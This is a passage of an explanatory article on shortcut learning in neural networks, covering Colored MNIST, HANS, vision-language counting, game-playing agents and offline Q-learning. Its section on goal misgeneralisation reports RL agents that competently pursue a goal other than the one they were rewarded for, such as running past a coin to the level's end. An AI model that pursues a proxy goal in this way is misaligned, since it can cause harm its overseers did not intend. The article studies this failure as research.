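With ordinary training, the network averaged 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the reversed test over ten runs. The test score's standard deviation between runs was only 0.6 points, so bad luck cannot explain the low score. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% on the training data, so the network must also have memorised some individual images. Always following the colour would score 10% on the reversed test and always following the shape would score 75%, so 17.1% fits a network that mostly follows the colour but follows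 the shape in about one out of nine images where the two disagree.

The network could learn the shapes. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained it on the same images without colour, it scored 73.0% on the test.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. When the two point to different labels, colour is right 65% of the time. Even a perfect learner would therefore always choose the label that colour suggests, using shape only to adjust its confidence, and would score only 10% on the reversed test. In the parity puzzle, the learner picked up an association that the full set of strings did not contain, whereas the association between colour and label is real but stops holding when the test begins.

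Colour is also easier to learn. Suppose a network had one input for colour and another for shape, both coded as +1 or −1. The first step of gradient descent would change the colour weight 1.4 times as much as the shape weight, because colour agrees with the label more often. A real network receives only pixels. It can read the colour by subtracting the green pixels from the red ones, but it has to combine many pixels into strokes to recognise a digit, so it tends to learn colour first. Once the network gets most answers right by using colour, less error remains to drive the learning of shapes.

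Networks can rely on a simpler feature even when it is not the better predictor. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data with several predictive features, one of them simpler than the others. Networks of several designs relied on the simplest feature alone. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simplest feature, and stayed at 1 when they randomised all the others. Adding more of the complex features did not change this. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously define this bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

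*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often present a preference for simple rules as an advantage, a kind of Occam's razor that helps networks generalise. The preference does harm when the simple rule a network has learned stops working.

The same networks learn the shapes when shape predicts the label better than colour does in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained networks on each pair of the three colour settings and tested them on the third. When one of the two training sets had reversed colours, colour predicted the label correctly in only 45% or 50% of the training images, and ordinary training reached about 73% accuracy on the third setting.

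### A cue removed and a cue reversed

The accuracy of a classifier that uses only colour is the share of images whose colour agrees with the label. If the colours become random, they carry no information about the label and accuracy falls to 50%. The drop in AUC to 0.5 in the simplicity experiments is an example. Accuracy falls below 50% only if the colour points to the wrong label more often than the right one. If the cue only weakens, agreeing with the label in 60% of images instead of 90%, accuracy is still above chance.

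A network that also uses shape to some extent does slightly better with both random and reversed colours. If the network of Arjovsky and colleagues follows the shape in one of every nine images where shape and colour disagree, it would score about 53% with random colours, compared with the 17% it scored with reversed ones. For a network like this, accuracy near chance suggests that a cue has disappeared, while accuracy far below chance suggests that it has reversed.

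Inverting all the network's answers on the reversed test would raise its accuracy from 17.1% to 82.9%, higher than that of the network that saw no colours. But knowing to invert them requires some correctly labelled examples from the new situation.

### Invariant risk minimisation and its critics

Ordinary training pools the two halves of the training data and so loses a clue. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other, whereas shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. More exactly, it looks for an internal representation of the input such that a single final classifier is the best one in all environments. The practical version minimises

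Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, Φ is the network's output, *w* is a number that multiplies this output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a slightly larger or smaller *w* would lower the loss in one of the environments, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows.

A network that uses only colour cannot avoid the penalty, because no single output for a red image is best in both environments. On the log-odds scale, the best output is ln 4, or about 1.39, in the 80% environment and ln 9, or about 2.20, in the 90% environment. For shape, the best output is ln 3, or about 1.10, in both environments.

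With IRM, accuracy was 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the reversed test, not far below that of the network that saw no colours. This result depended heavily on the settings, which, according to *Fishr* (2021), came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, then compared it with ordinary training and seven other methods under equal conditions. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the study three times. The results on the reversed test depended on which data they used to choose among the 20 combinations.

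| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training environment in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the reversed environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

This is because the colour rule scores about 85% on images from the training environments, while the shape rule cannot exceed 75%. Choosing the settings that score highest on those images therefore rejects the networks that ignore colour. IRM has an advantage only if the researcher can check the settings on reversed data, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way to compare methods. A researcher with labelled data from the new environment could also train on it.

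Across seven collections of images and 45,900 trained networks, none of the methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a different coloured version of MNIST, where it never did better than ordinary training, even with the original code. A network trained on grey images solved the task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM failed on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour instead of shape had the stable relation to the label.

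These criticisms are of the remedy, and they make the original failure look more robust. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with held-out images from the training environments, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed test. Ordinary training averages 52.0% on Colored MNIST, about what guessing would score, but that average hides the failure because it combines two scores of about 73% with one of 10%.

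### Sentences that share all their words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, a relation called entailment. MNLI, a widely used training set, contains 392,702 such pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were taking a shortcut by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

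McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs, called HANS, in which the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis. The hypothesis follows in half of them. It does not follow in this pair, for example:

- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

The overlap rule gives "entailment" here, although in the premise the actor pays the doctor. Two other parts of HANS test narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise (a subsequence). In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause (a constituent).

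McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical tree, and BERT had already learned from a large amount of text before its training on MNLI. These were their accuracies on the pairs that are not entailments, where a coin toss would get 50%:

| Model | General overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
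| DA | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the entailed pairs, all four models were right at least 95% of the time, so BERT's average over all of HANS was about 55%, slightly above chance. Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so across the whole dataset overlap carries no information and is in effect removed as a cue. On the pairs that are not entailments, overlap always points to the wrong answer, and always answering "entailment" would score 0%. The below-chance scores appear only when these pairs are counted separately.

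If anything, the 50% baseline is too low. The models chose among three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), and McCoy and colleagues counted the last two as "not entailment", so guessing uniformly among the three would have been right on 67% of these pairs.

People did not show the same bias. Participants recruited online answered 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others correctly, and three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 online participants for mistakes on simple control questions, so the overall accuracy of 76% may be higher than a typical participant's. Still, the near-equal scores on both kinds of pair suggest that people's errors had a different cause from the classifiers' errors.

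When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates as HANS to BERT's training data, its accuracy rose to 100% on every part of the test. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they left some of them out of the added data. BERT's accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped still rose from 0% to 100%, although it had not been trained on that template. But its accuracy on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained many passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to treat every passive that way.

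BERT's 16% on the general overlap pairs comes from a single trained network. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that repeating the same training gave accuracies from 5% to 55% on these pairs, even though the networks did about equally well on ordinary MNLI pairs. Training on MNLI alone evidently does not determine which rule a network learns.

### Whether the reversals are artificial

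Some of these failures involve cues that were already in the data, not ones an experimenter added. Arjovsky and colleagues created both the cue and its reversal in Colored MNIST. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues collected cases in which word overlap misleads, but the association between overlap and entailment was already in MNLI. *When Benchmarks Mislead* gives an example that nobody designed as a test, in which text length predicts the label in existing collections of fake news and sarcasm in three languages. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also looks for correlations that models picked up from ordinary data, and points out that listing every possible shortcut in web-scale training data is impractical.

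Networks therefore do learn shortcuts from natural data, but a complete reversal of the cue is a much stronger condition. In new data, the cue may only weaken, which lowers accuracy without pushing it below chance. Scores on reversed tests are good evidence of which features a network uses, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in practice.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models have since improved on the HANS scores from 2019. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title partly by testing models on the general overlap part of HANS. But size alone may not be enough. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a far smaller model. In their own tests, models learned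 a task from a few examples in the prompt, and even very large ones were prone to rely on surface shortcuts. Models trained on more code did better. Asking the models to write out their reasoning often lowered their accuracy on sentences unlike the examples, even where it raised accuracy on similar ones.

Ordinary training still produces this failure. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training on MNLI scores 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs with general overlap and 52.4% on HANS as a whole. A proposed remedy raised the first score to 54.3%, but with a spread of nearly 19 points either way over three training runs. BERT dates from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

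Models that answer questions about images provide more relevant evidence. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count features in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models averaged 17% accuracy. Removing the background raised this by 21 points, which suggests that the familiar setting had prompted the familiar number. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) compared normal images with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual number.

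Counting questions have no fixed list of answers and so no natural chance level. Guessing at random between the usual number and the true one would score 50%. By that standard, the models tested by Vo and colleagues did much worse than chance and those tested by Gavrikov and colleagues did about as well as chance, but the two studies used different images and models.

Language models can also fail on a question with only two answers, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. A short distance is normally a good reason to walk, but here the car has to come too. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 18 prompts each, from three scenarios of this kind. Six of the models together got 9 of 108 prompts right (8%), while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, which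 is good evidence that the distance was the misleading cue. The researchers measured which answer each model gave a higher probability straight after the prompt, so the models had no chance to reason first. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake in full written answers about a car wash 50 metres away.

Reasoning before answering can correct the error. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with no further instructions, and it wrongly recommended walking every time. With instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with these instructions alone, but in only 0% or 30% of trials when they were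 part of a longer prompt. Both studies repeated a single question already known to mislead models. They show that a newer model can score far below 50% on such a question with one prompt and get it right every time with another.

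## Game-playing agents on levels they did not train on

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it observes next. One bad choice in an unfamiliar situation can therefore make it lose the game, as when the agent in the earlier maze example kept walking into a wall.

Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent starts with a more or less random policy and plays many rounds, called episodes. It receives a numerical reward for events such as picking up a coin, and the training method adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Q-learning trains the network to estimate each action's value, which is the total future reward that follows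 from it. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN is the best-known version of Q-learning with a deep network.

For years, researchers usually tested these agents on the levels they had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) still described this as customary. A high score on familiar levels does not show whether an agent has learned to play the game or has memorised which buttons to press. The practice made sense while the main question was whether a network could learn a difficult game at all. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) also calls it reasonable when training covers so many situations that the agent will hardly ever meet a new one.

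### New levels of the same game

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built a game called CoinRun to separate the two. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels, and the training and test levels come from the same distribution.

The agents trained with PPO on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on a new level in every episode. Every experiment was repeated five times with two network designs, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

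| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Both kinds of agent failed on a third of the new levels when trained on 100 levels. The performance gap between training levels and new ones almost disappeared with enough training levels, and the deeper network needed far fewer of them. In a harder variant with coins scattered across platforms, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, while agents trained on unlimited levels averaged 15.9 on new ones.

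Cobbe and colleagues report no random baseline. An agent that solves two thirds of new CoinRun levels probably does better than random action, since a character moving at random would often run into an obstacle. The 2.2 points in the harder variant are more difficult to judge, because a random player would also collect a coin sometimes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the same idea to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. In all of them, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a deterministic policy can get stuck in a loop.

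Average scores can also hide catastrophic mistakes. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, 2019) found that agents could play perfectly in their training environments and still fail dangerously in new ones. In a simple grid world, averaging several networks and adding a classifier that blocks dangerous actions made catastrophes much rarer. Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, although the networks' uncertainty helped to predict one a few steps ahead. These results compare new environments with training environments. They don't show that the agents did worse than random play, because a random player would also run into danger.

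### Small changes to a familiar situation

An agent can also fail on the level it trained on. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it crosses each segment. The episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player.

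Witty and colleagues wrote a copy of the game that let them change the board before play began, and trained a DQN agent on the normal version. In one example, they filled in one segment in advance. This put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. The agent could not have met this position in training, because segments only fill up when the player crosses them.

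The worst results came from filling in one to four segments and from moving the player's starting point. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segment. In another of these failures, described by Charniak, the game had one enemy fewer than in training, and the agent never left the start because it kept trying to walk into a wall. The altered boards were not much harder in themselves, since an agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward and one trained with random starting points earned 90%.

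Witty and colleagues also give no random baseline, but the rules of Amidar allow a partial comparison. The game has no negative rewards, so a player who crosses no segment in an episode gets the lowest possible score. A random player would sometimes cross one. The agent therefore probably did worse than random play in the episodes where it crossed no segment, although its average over all episodes may not have been lower.

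The agents' value estimates had small errors in both directions on the normal board, but were always too high on the altered boards. The agents earned least where the estimates were furthest off.

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) kept the environment the same and changed only the position from which an agent took over. They used several methods to train agents to control simulated robots, ten per method. One agent ran the robot for a while, and then another had to continue without letting it fall. The second agent took over at positions from the first agent's best runs, from which the first agent could nearly always continue itself.

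On the Humanoid, a two-legged robot, the ten PPO agents failed on average from 3.9% of the positions in their own runs and from 81.6% of the positions that other PPO agents had reached. Agents trained with SAC, another standard method, failed from 0.9% and 38.0%, respectively. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, no method failed from more than about 10% of positions. Videos of the SAC agents suggest that they failed because each had learned to balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture, and an agent that took over from another had to change the posture without falling.

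Lan and colleagues did not measure a random baseline, but a humanoid robot moving at random would almost certainly fall over, so a failure rate of 81.6% is probably still better than random.

Unlike in Amidar, the value estimates helped predict falls. On positions from other SAC agents, a SAC agent's estimates averaged 103 when the agent later fell and 305 when it did not. On positions from its own runs, they averaged about 590.

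### Why a confident policy can lose to a random one

None of these experiments compared a trained agent with random play. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* and also gave a theoretical reason why an agent can do worse than random play. Their reason applies even when the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

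They illustrate the problem with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so standard training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

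The formal argument begins with what the training levels leave open. A limited number of levels is consistent with many different environments, for example with many different ways in which maps could correspond to enclosures. Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent's situation at test time as a draw from these possibilities. One environment M is drawn from the probability distribution P(M|D), where D is the training experience, and the agent has to play in it without knowing which one it is. If M really does come from the assumed distribution, the expected score of a policy π on the test is

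J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

which is its average score over the environments that the training data leave possible. The screen may show everything that matters, but the agent does not know what all of it means.

Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call their version an epistemic POMDP, because the unobserved part is a fact the agent has not learned. A fully observed game always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. In a partially observed game, the best policy generally also depends on what has happened so far, and the best policy without memory may have to randomize between actions. Standard training treats the game as fully observed, so it tends towards a single confident action in each situation.

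A guessing game makes the cost of this confidence easy to calculate. The agent sees an image with one of ten possible labels and guesses until it is right, and the cost is the number of guesses. Suppose that its favourite label is right for 90% of new images, and that the other nine labels are equally likely when it is wrong. If it always repeats its favourite and the game stops after 100 guesses, the average cost is

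0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

Guessing at random costs about 10. A player that starts with the favourite and then works through the other labels needs 1 guess for 90% of the images and 6 on average for the rest, or 1.5 overall. The limit on guesses makes a large difference to the deterministic policy:

| Policy | Average guesses, limit of 100 | Average guesses, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the favourite | 10.9 | 2.9 |
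| Guess at random every time | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Favourite first, then guess at random | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Favourite first, then eliminate | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The deterministic policy needs an accuracy of about 91% to beat random guessing when the limit is 100, but only about 60% when the limit is 20. A classifier with 90% accuracy can therefore be worse than random guessing or much better, depending only on how long it can repeat a mistake.

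Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 images and set a limit of 20 guesses per image. On new images, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it reached the limit. It did worse than a version that guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and worse than one that ruled out labels as they proved wrong. All three had the same score in training because they labeled every training image correctly on the first guess. The experiment shows that trying other labels after a wrong guess helps, but it does not show that the DQN agent did worse than purely random guessing. With a limit of 20, the agent would have done worse than random only if it had labeled fewer than about 60% of new images correctly.

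A policy without memory cannot rule out labels it has already tried. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best such policy for a game with no limit on guesses. It chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's chance of being right. In the example above, the square root of 0.9 equals the sum of the other nine square roots, so the agent should guess the most likely label only half of the time, even though that label has a 90% chance of being right. It then needs 3.6 guesses on average. If it always guessed the most likely label, the average would be infinite, because it would never get one image in ten right.

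They also prove that random play can beat a policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment. Suppose an action earns 1 point in 99% of the environments and loses 199 points in the remaining 1%. Always taking it averages 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 point per step. A player that chooses at random between this action and doing nothing averages −0.5, which is better only because it takes the action half as often. Always doing nothing would score 0. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

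Randomness has to come at the right moment to be useful. In another of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right. With ten choices, an agent that picks at random each time reaches the goal in one attempt out of 1,024. An agent that always goes left succeeds every time if the goal is on the left and never if it is on the right. The best policy without memory picks its first direction at random and then keeps to it, which succeeds half the time. So adding the same amount of randomness to every choice is not a general solution, although it can help. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that forcing some random actions during training, or rewarding the agent for varying its actions, improved scores on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried.

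The clearest below-random result comes from Maze, one of the Procgen games. Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO agent on only 50 mazes. As training went on, its score on new mazes fell, and it finished below the random policy it had started with. The new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, so the failure did not require unusual mazes. Ghosh and colleagues report the scores only in a graph, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

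PPO assigns probabilities to actions instead of always choosing the same one, so the guessing game is only an approximate model of what happened. The paper's tests of a remedy called LEEP give the explanation some support. LEEP trains four policies on different but overlapping sets of levels and discourages them from becoming too different. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours, so it stays more random where the four differ. With 50 mazes, LEEP avoided the decline. With the usual 200 training levels, it clearly beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. An ensemble of separately trained policies also improved on PPO in Maze, but by less, which suggests that having several networks accounts for only part of the gain.

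### Loops in a small grid

Charniak studied the same problem in a much simpler game. A player moves up, down, left or right in a square room with 25 free squares and has 100 moves to reach a goal. Charniak trained agents on 1 to 16 combinations of start and goal. He then tested them on ten new combinations, always with the goal on a square it had never occupied in training, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

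An agent trained with Q-learning, which always took the action with the highest value estimate, finished only 5 to 9% of the new games. In nearly all of them it got into a loop. For example, it rated moving up highest on one square and moving down highest on the square above. An agent trained with REINFORCE, which picks actions at random according to their learned probabilities, finished 18 to 28%.

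These two agents differ in how they learned as well as in how they choose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deterministic choice. Charniak mentions a better comparison in a footnote, where he says that letting the Q-learning agent choose partly at random during the test "improves extrapolation greatly". But he gives no figures, and he set the method aside because it behaved oddly in ways he could not explain.

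Charniak also gives no random baseline, but the room is simple enough to calculate one. If the start and the goal are equally likely to be on any square, a player that picks one of the four directions at random needs about 56 moves on average to reach the goal, and gets there within 100 moves in roughly 80 to 85% of games. Both of his agents, including the one that chose its actions with some randomness, therefore did far worse than random play, and worse than they did before training.

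Much of this happens because the network received the board as a list of squares with their contents. Moving the goal changes only the entries for its old and new squares, so the input is almost the same as in training, and an agent trained with the goal in one place still walks towards that place.

When Charniak redrew the board so that the agent was always at the centre, an agent trained with REINFORCE on 16 games finished 90% of new games. With a single training game it finished 35%, still well below random play. When Charniak also built the symmetry of the room into the network, so that what it learned about a wall on its left applied to a wall on its right, the agent finished 100% of new games after training on 16 and 89% after training on one.

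### Skilful play towards the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment, yet acts capably and seems to pursue something other than what the reward was for. An agent that goes to where the goal used to be, for example, can still navigate. The paper distinguishes this from the Amidar agent's failure to do anything useful. The position of the goal is a shortcut, much like the colour of the digits in Colored MNIST.

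Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent avoided obstacles and reached the coin reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In Maze, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another agent learned to find a yellow line. In mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape.

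An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal does not perfectly match the right one in training. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

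"Goal" here is a description of behaviour, and several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. PPO also trains a critic, an output that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic had learned a different shortcut on the same levels. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it.

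A skilled agent can do worse than a random one because it goes quickly to the wrong place and stays there. Suppose an agent in Charniak's room has learned to take a shortest path from one corner to the opposite one and then stay there. On its way it crosses seven of the other 23 squares. If the goal is now on one of those 23 squares, chosen at random, the agent finds it about 30% of the time. A random walker would find it roughly 80% of the time because it keeps visiting new squares.

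This depends on random movement being safe. In CoinRun, a player has to get past deadly obstacles to reach most of the places where the coin might be, and an agent that runs skilfully to the end will at least pass some of the coins. But where the wrong goal itself causes harm, a skilled agent can do damage that a random player would rarely cause.

Langosco and colleagues do not show that their agents did worse than random play. For CoinRun, they calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, given that it would sometimes touch the coin by accident. The real agent missed the coin less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The baseline assumes a competent player that runs to the end of the level, so it is of little use for comparing the agent with random movement. They do not report a random baseline for the other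 games.

### What kind of variety helps

The CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the performance gap between training levels and ordinary new ones. The coin was at the end of every training level, so this variety did not teach the agent to look for it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. Increasing that percentage reduced the misses further.

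In Maze the improvement was slower. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance with the cheese anywhere in the maze improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One explanation is that when the region is small, going to the corner already brings the agent close to the cheese, so it has little reason to change. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent can easily run past a coin in the middle of the level.

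Variety in the agent's starting positions can help too. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions. This nearly doubled the agent's reward on the altered boards and from positions human players had reached. Training longer without such variety slightly reduced its performance on altered boards. Lan and colleagues started some of their SAC agents' training episodes from positions the agents had reached earlier in training. In most settings, this cut failures after a handover by more than a factor of three.

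All of these remedies require someone to know what to vary, or at least to have enough informative training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines the case where such levels are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the coin in that level still earns 99.9% of the possible reward, so training to maximise the average does almost nothing to correct it.

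The paper proposes instead to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's own score. The agent's regret on the rare level is as large as it can be, regardless of how often that level comes up. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret.

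In practice, regret-based methods have to search for the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In generated grid worlds, they resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly chosen levels did, although they did not always find a policy that minimised the largest regret. They can also select only levels that the generator can produce. If the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, no selection method can show the agent that the reward comes from the coin rather than from reaching the end.

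## Agents trained on fixed records that overrate actions nobody tried

The agents in the game experiments practised on their training levels. If an agent overrated an action, it would sooner or later take that action and receive a lower reward than it had predicted. Offline reinforcement learning removes this check, because the agent learns from a log of what another player did and cannot try anything itself until training is over. Researchers want such methods for medicine, robotics and self-driving cars, where trial and error is dangerous or expensive but records already exist.

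The log is a list of steps (s, a, r, s′). In situation s the recorded player took action a, received reward r and arrived in situation s′. Q-learning can use such steps no matter who produced them. For each one, it updates the value estimate Q(s, a) as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

Here α sets the size of the update, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward comes from the log, but the last term is the network's estimate of how good s′ is. The maximum is taken over every action a′ allowed in s′, but the recorded player may have taken only one of them there, so the network's estimates for the others are extrapolations.

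### Why the maximum picks out mistakes

Errors that average zero can still do harm, because taking the maximum favours the estimates that are too high. Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions. One has a true value of 1 and appears many times in the log, and the network estimates its value exactly. The other nine each have a true value of 0 and never appear in the log. The network's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The good action has the highest estimate only if all nine errors are below 1, which has probability Φ(1/σ)⁹, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

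| Standard deviation of the errors | Good action has the highest estimate | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 5.9 |

A random choice finds the good action 10% of the time. Choosing by the estimates is worse than random once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.33, even though the network's estimate for the good action is exactly right. As the errors grow very large, the probability of choosing the good action falls towards 1 in 512, because the errors for the other nine actions must then all be negative. A real network's errors are not independent, since similar actions tend to get similar estimates. This leaves fewer separate chances for a large mistake, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how often it occurs.

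With a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate (last column) averages 3.0, although no action is worth more than 1. Q-learning uses this inflated number in the target for the step that led to s′. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an overestimate of 2 becomes 1.8 one step earlier and 1.62 two steps earlier. If the maximum adds a new overestimate *b* at every step, the total approaches *b*/(1 − γ), or 100*b* for a discount factor of 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes the same sequence, in which the maximum selects an optimistic error and later updates pass it to earlier steps.

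### An error that experience never corrects

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They illustrate it with two situations, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns a reward of 1 and leads to s₁. Taking a₀ in s₁ earns nothing but leads back to s₀. The log contains only these two steps, which together are the best possible behaviour.

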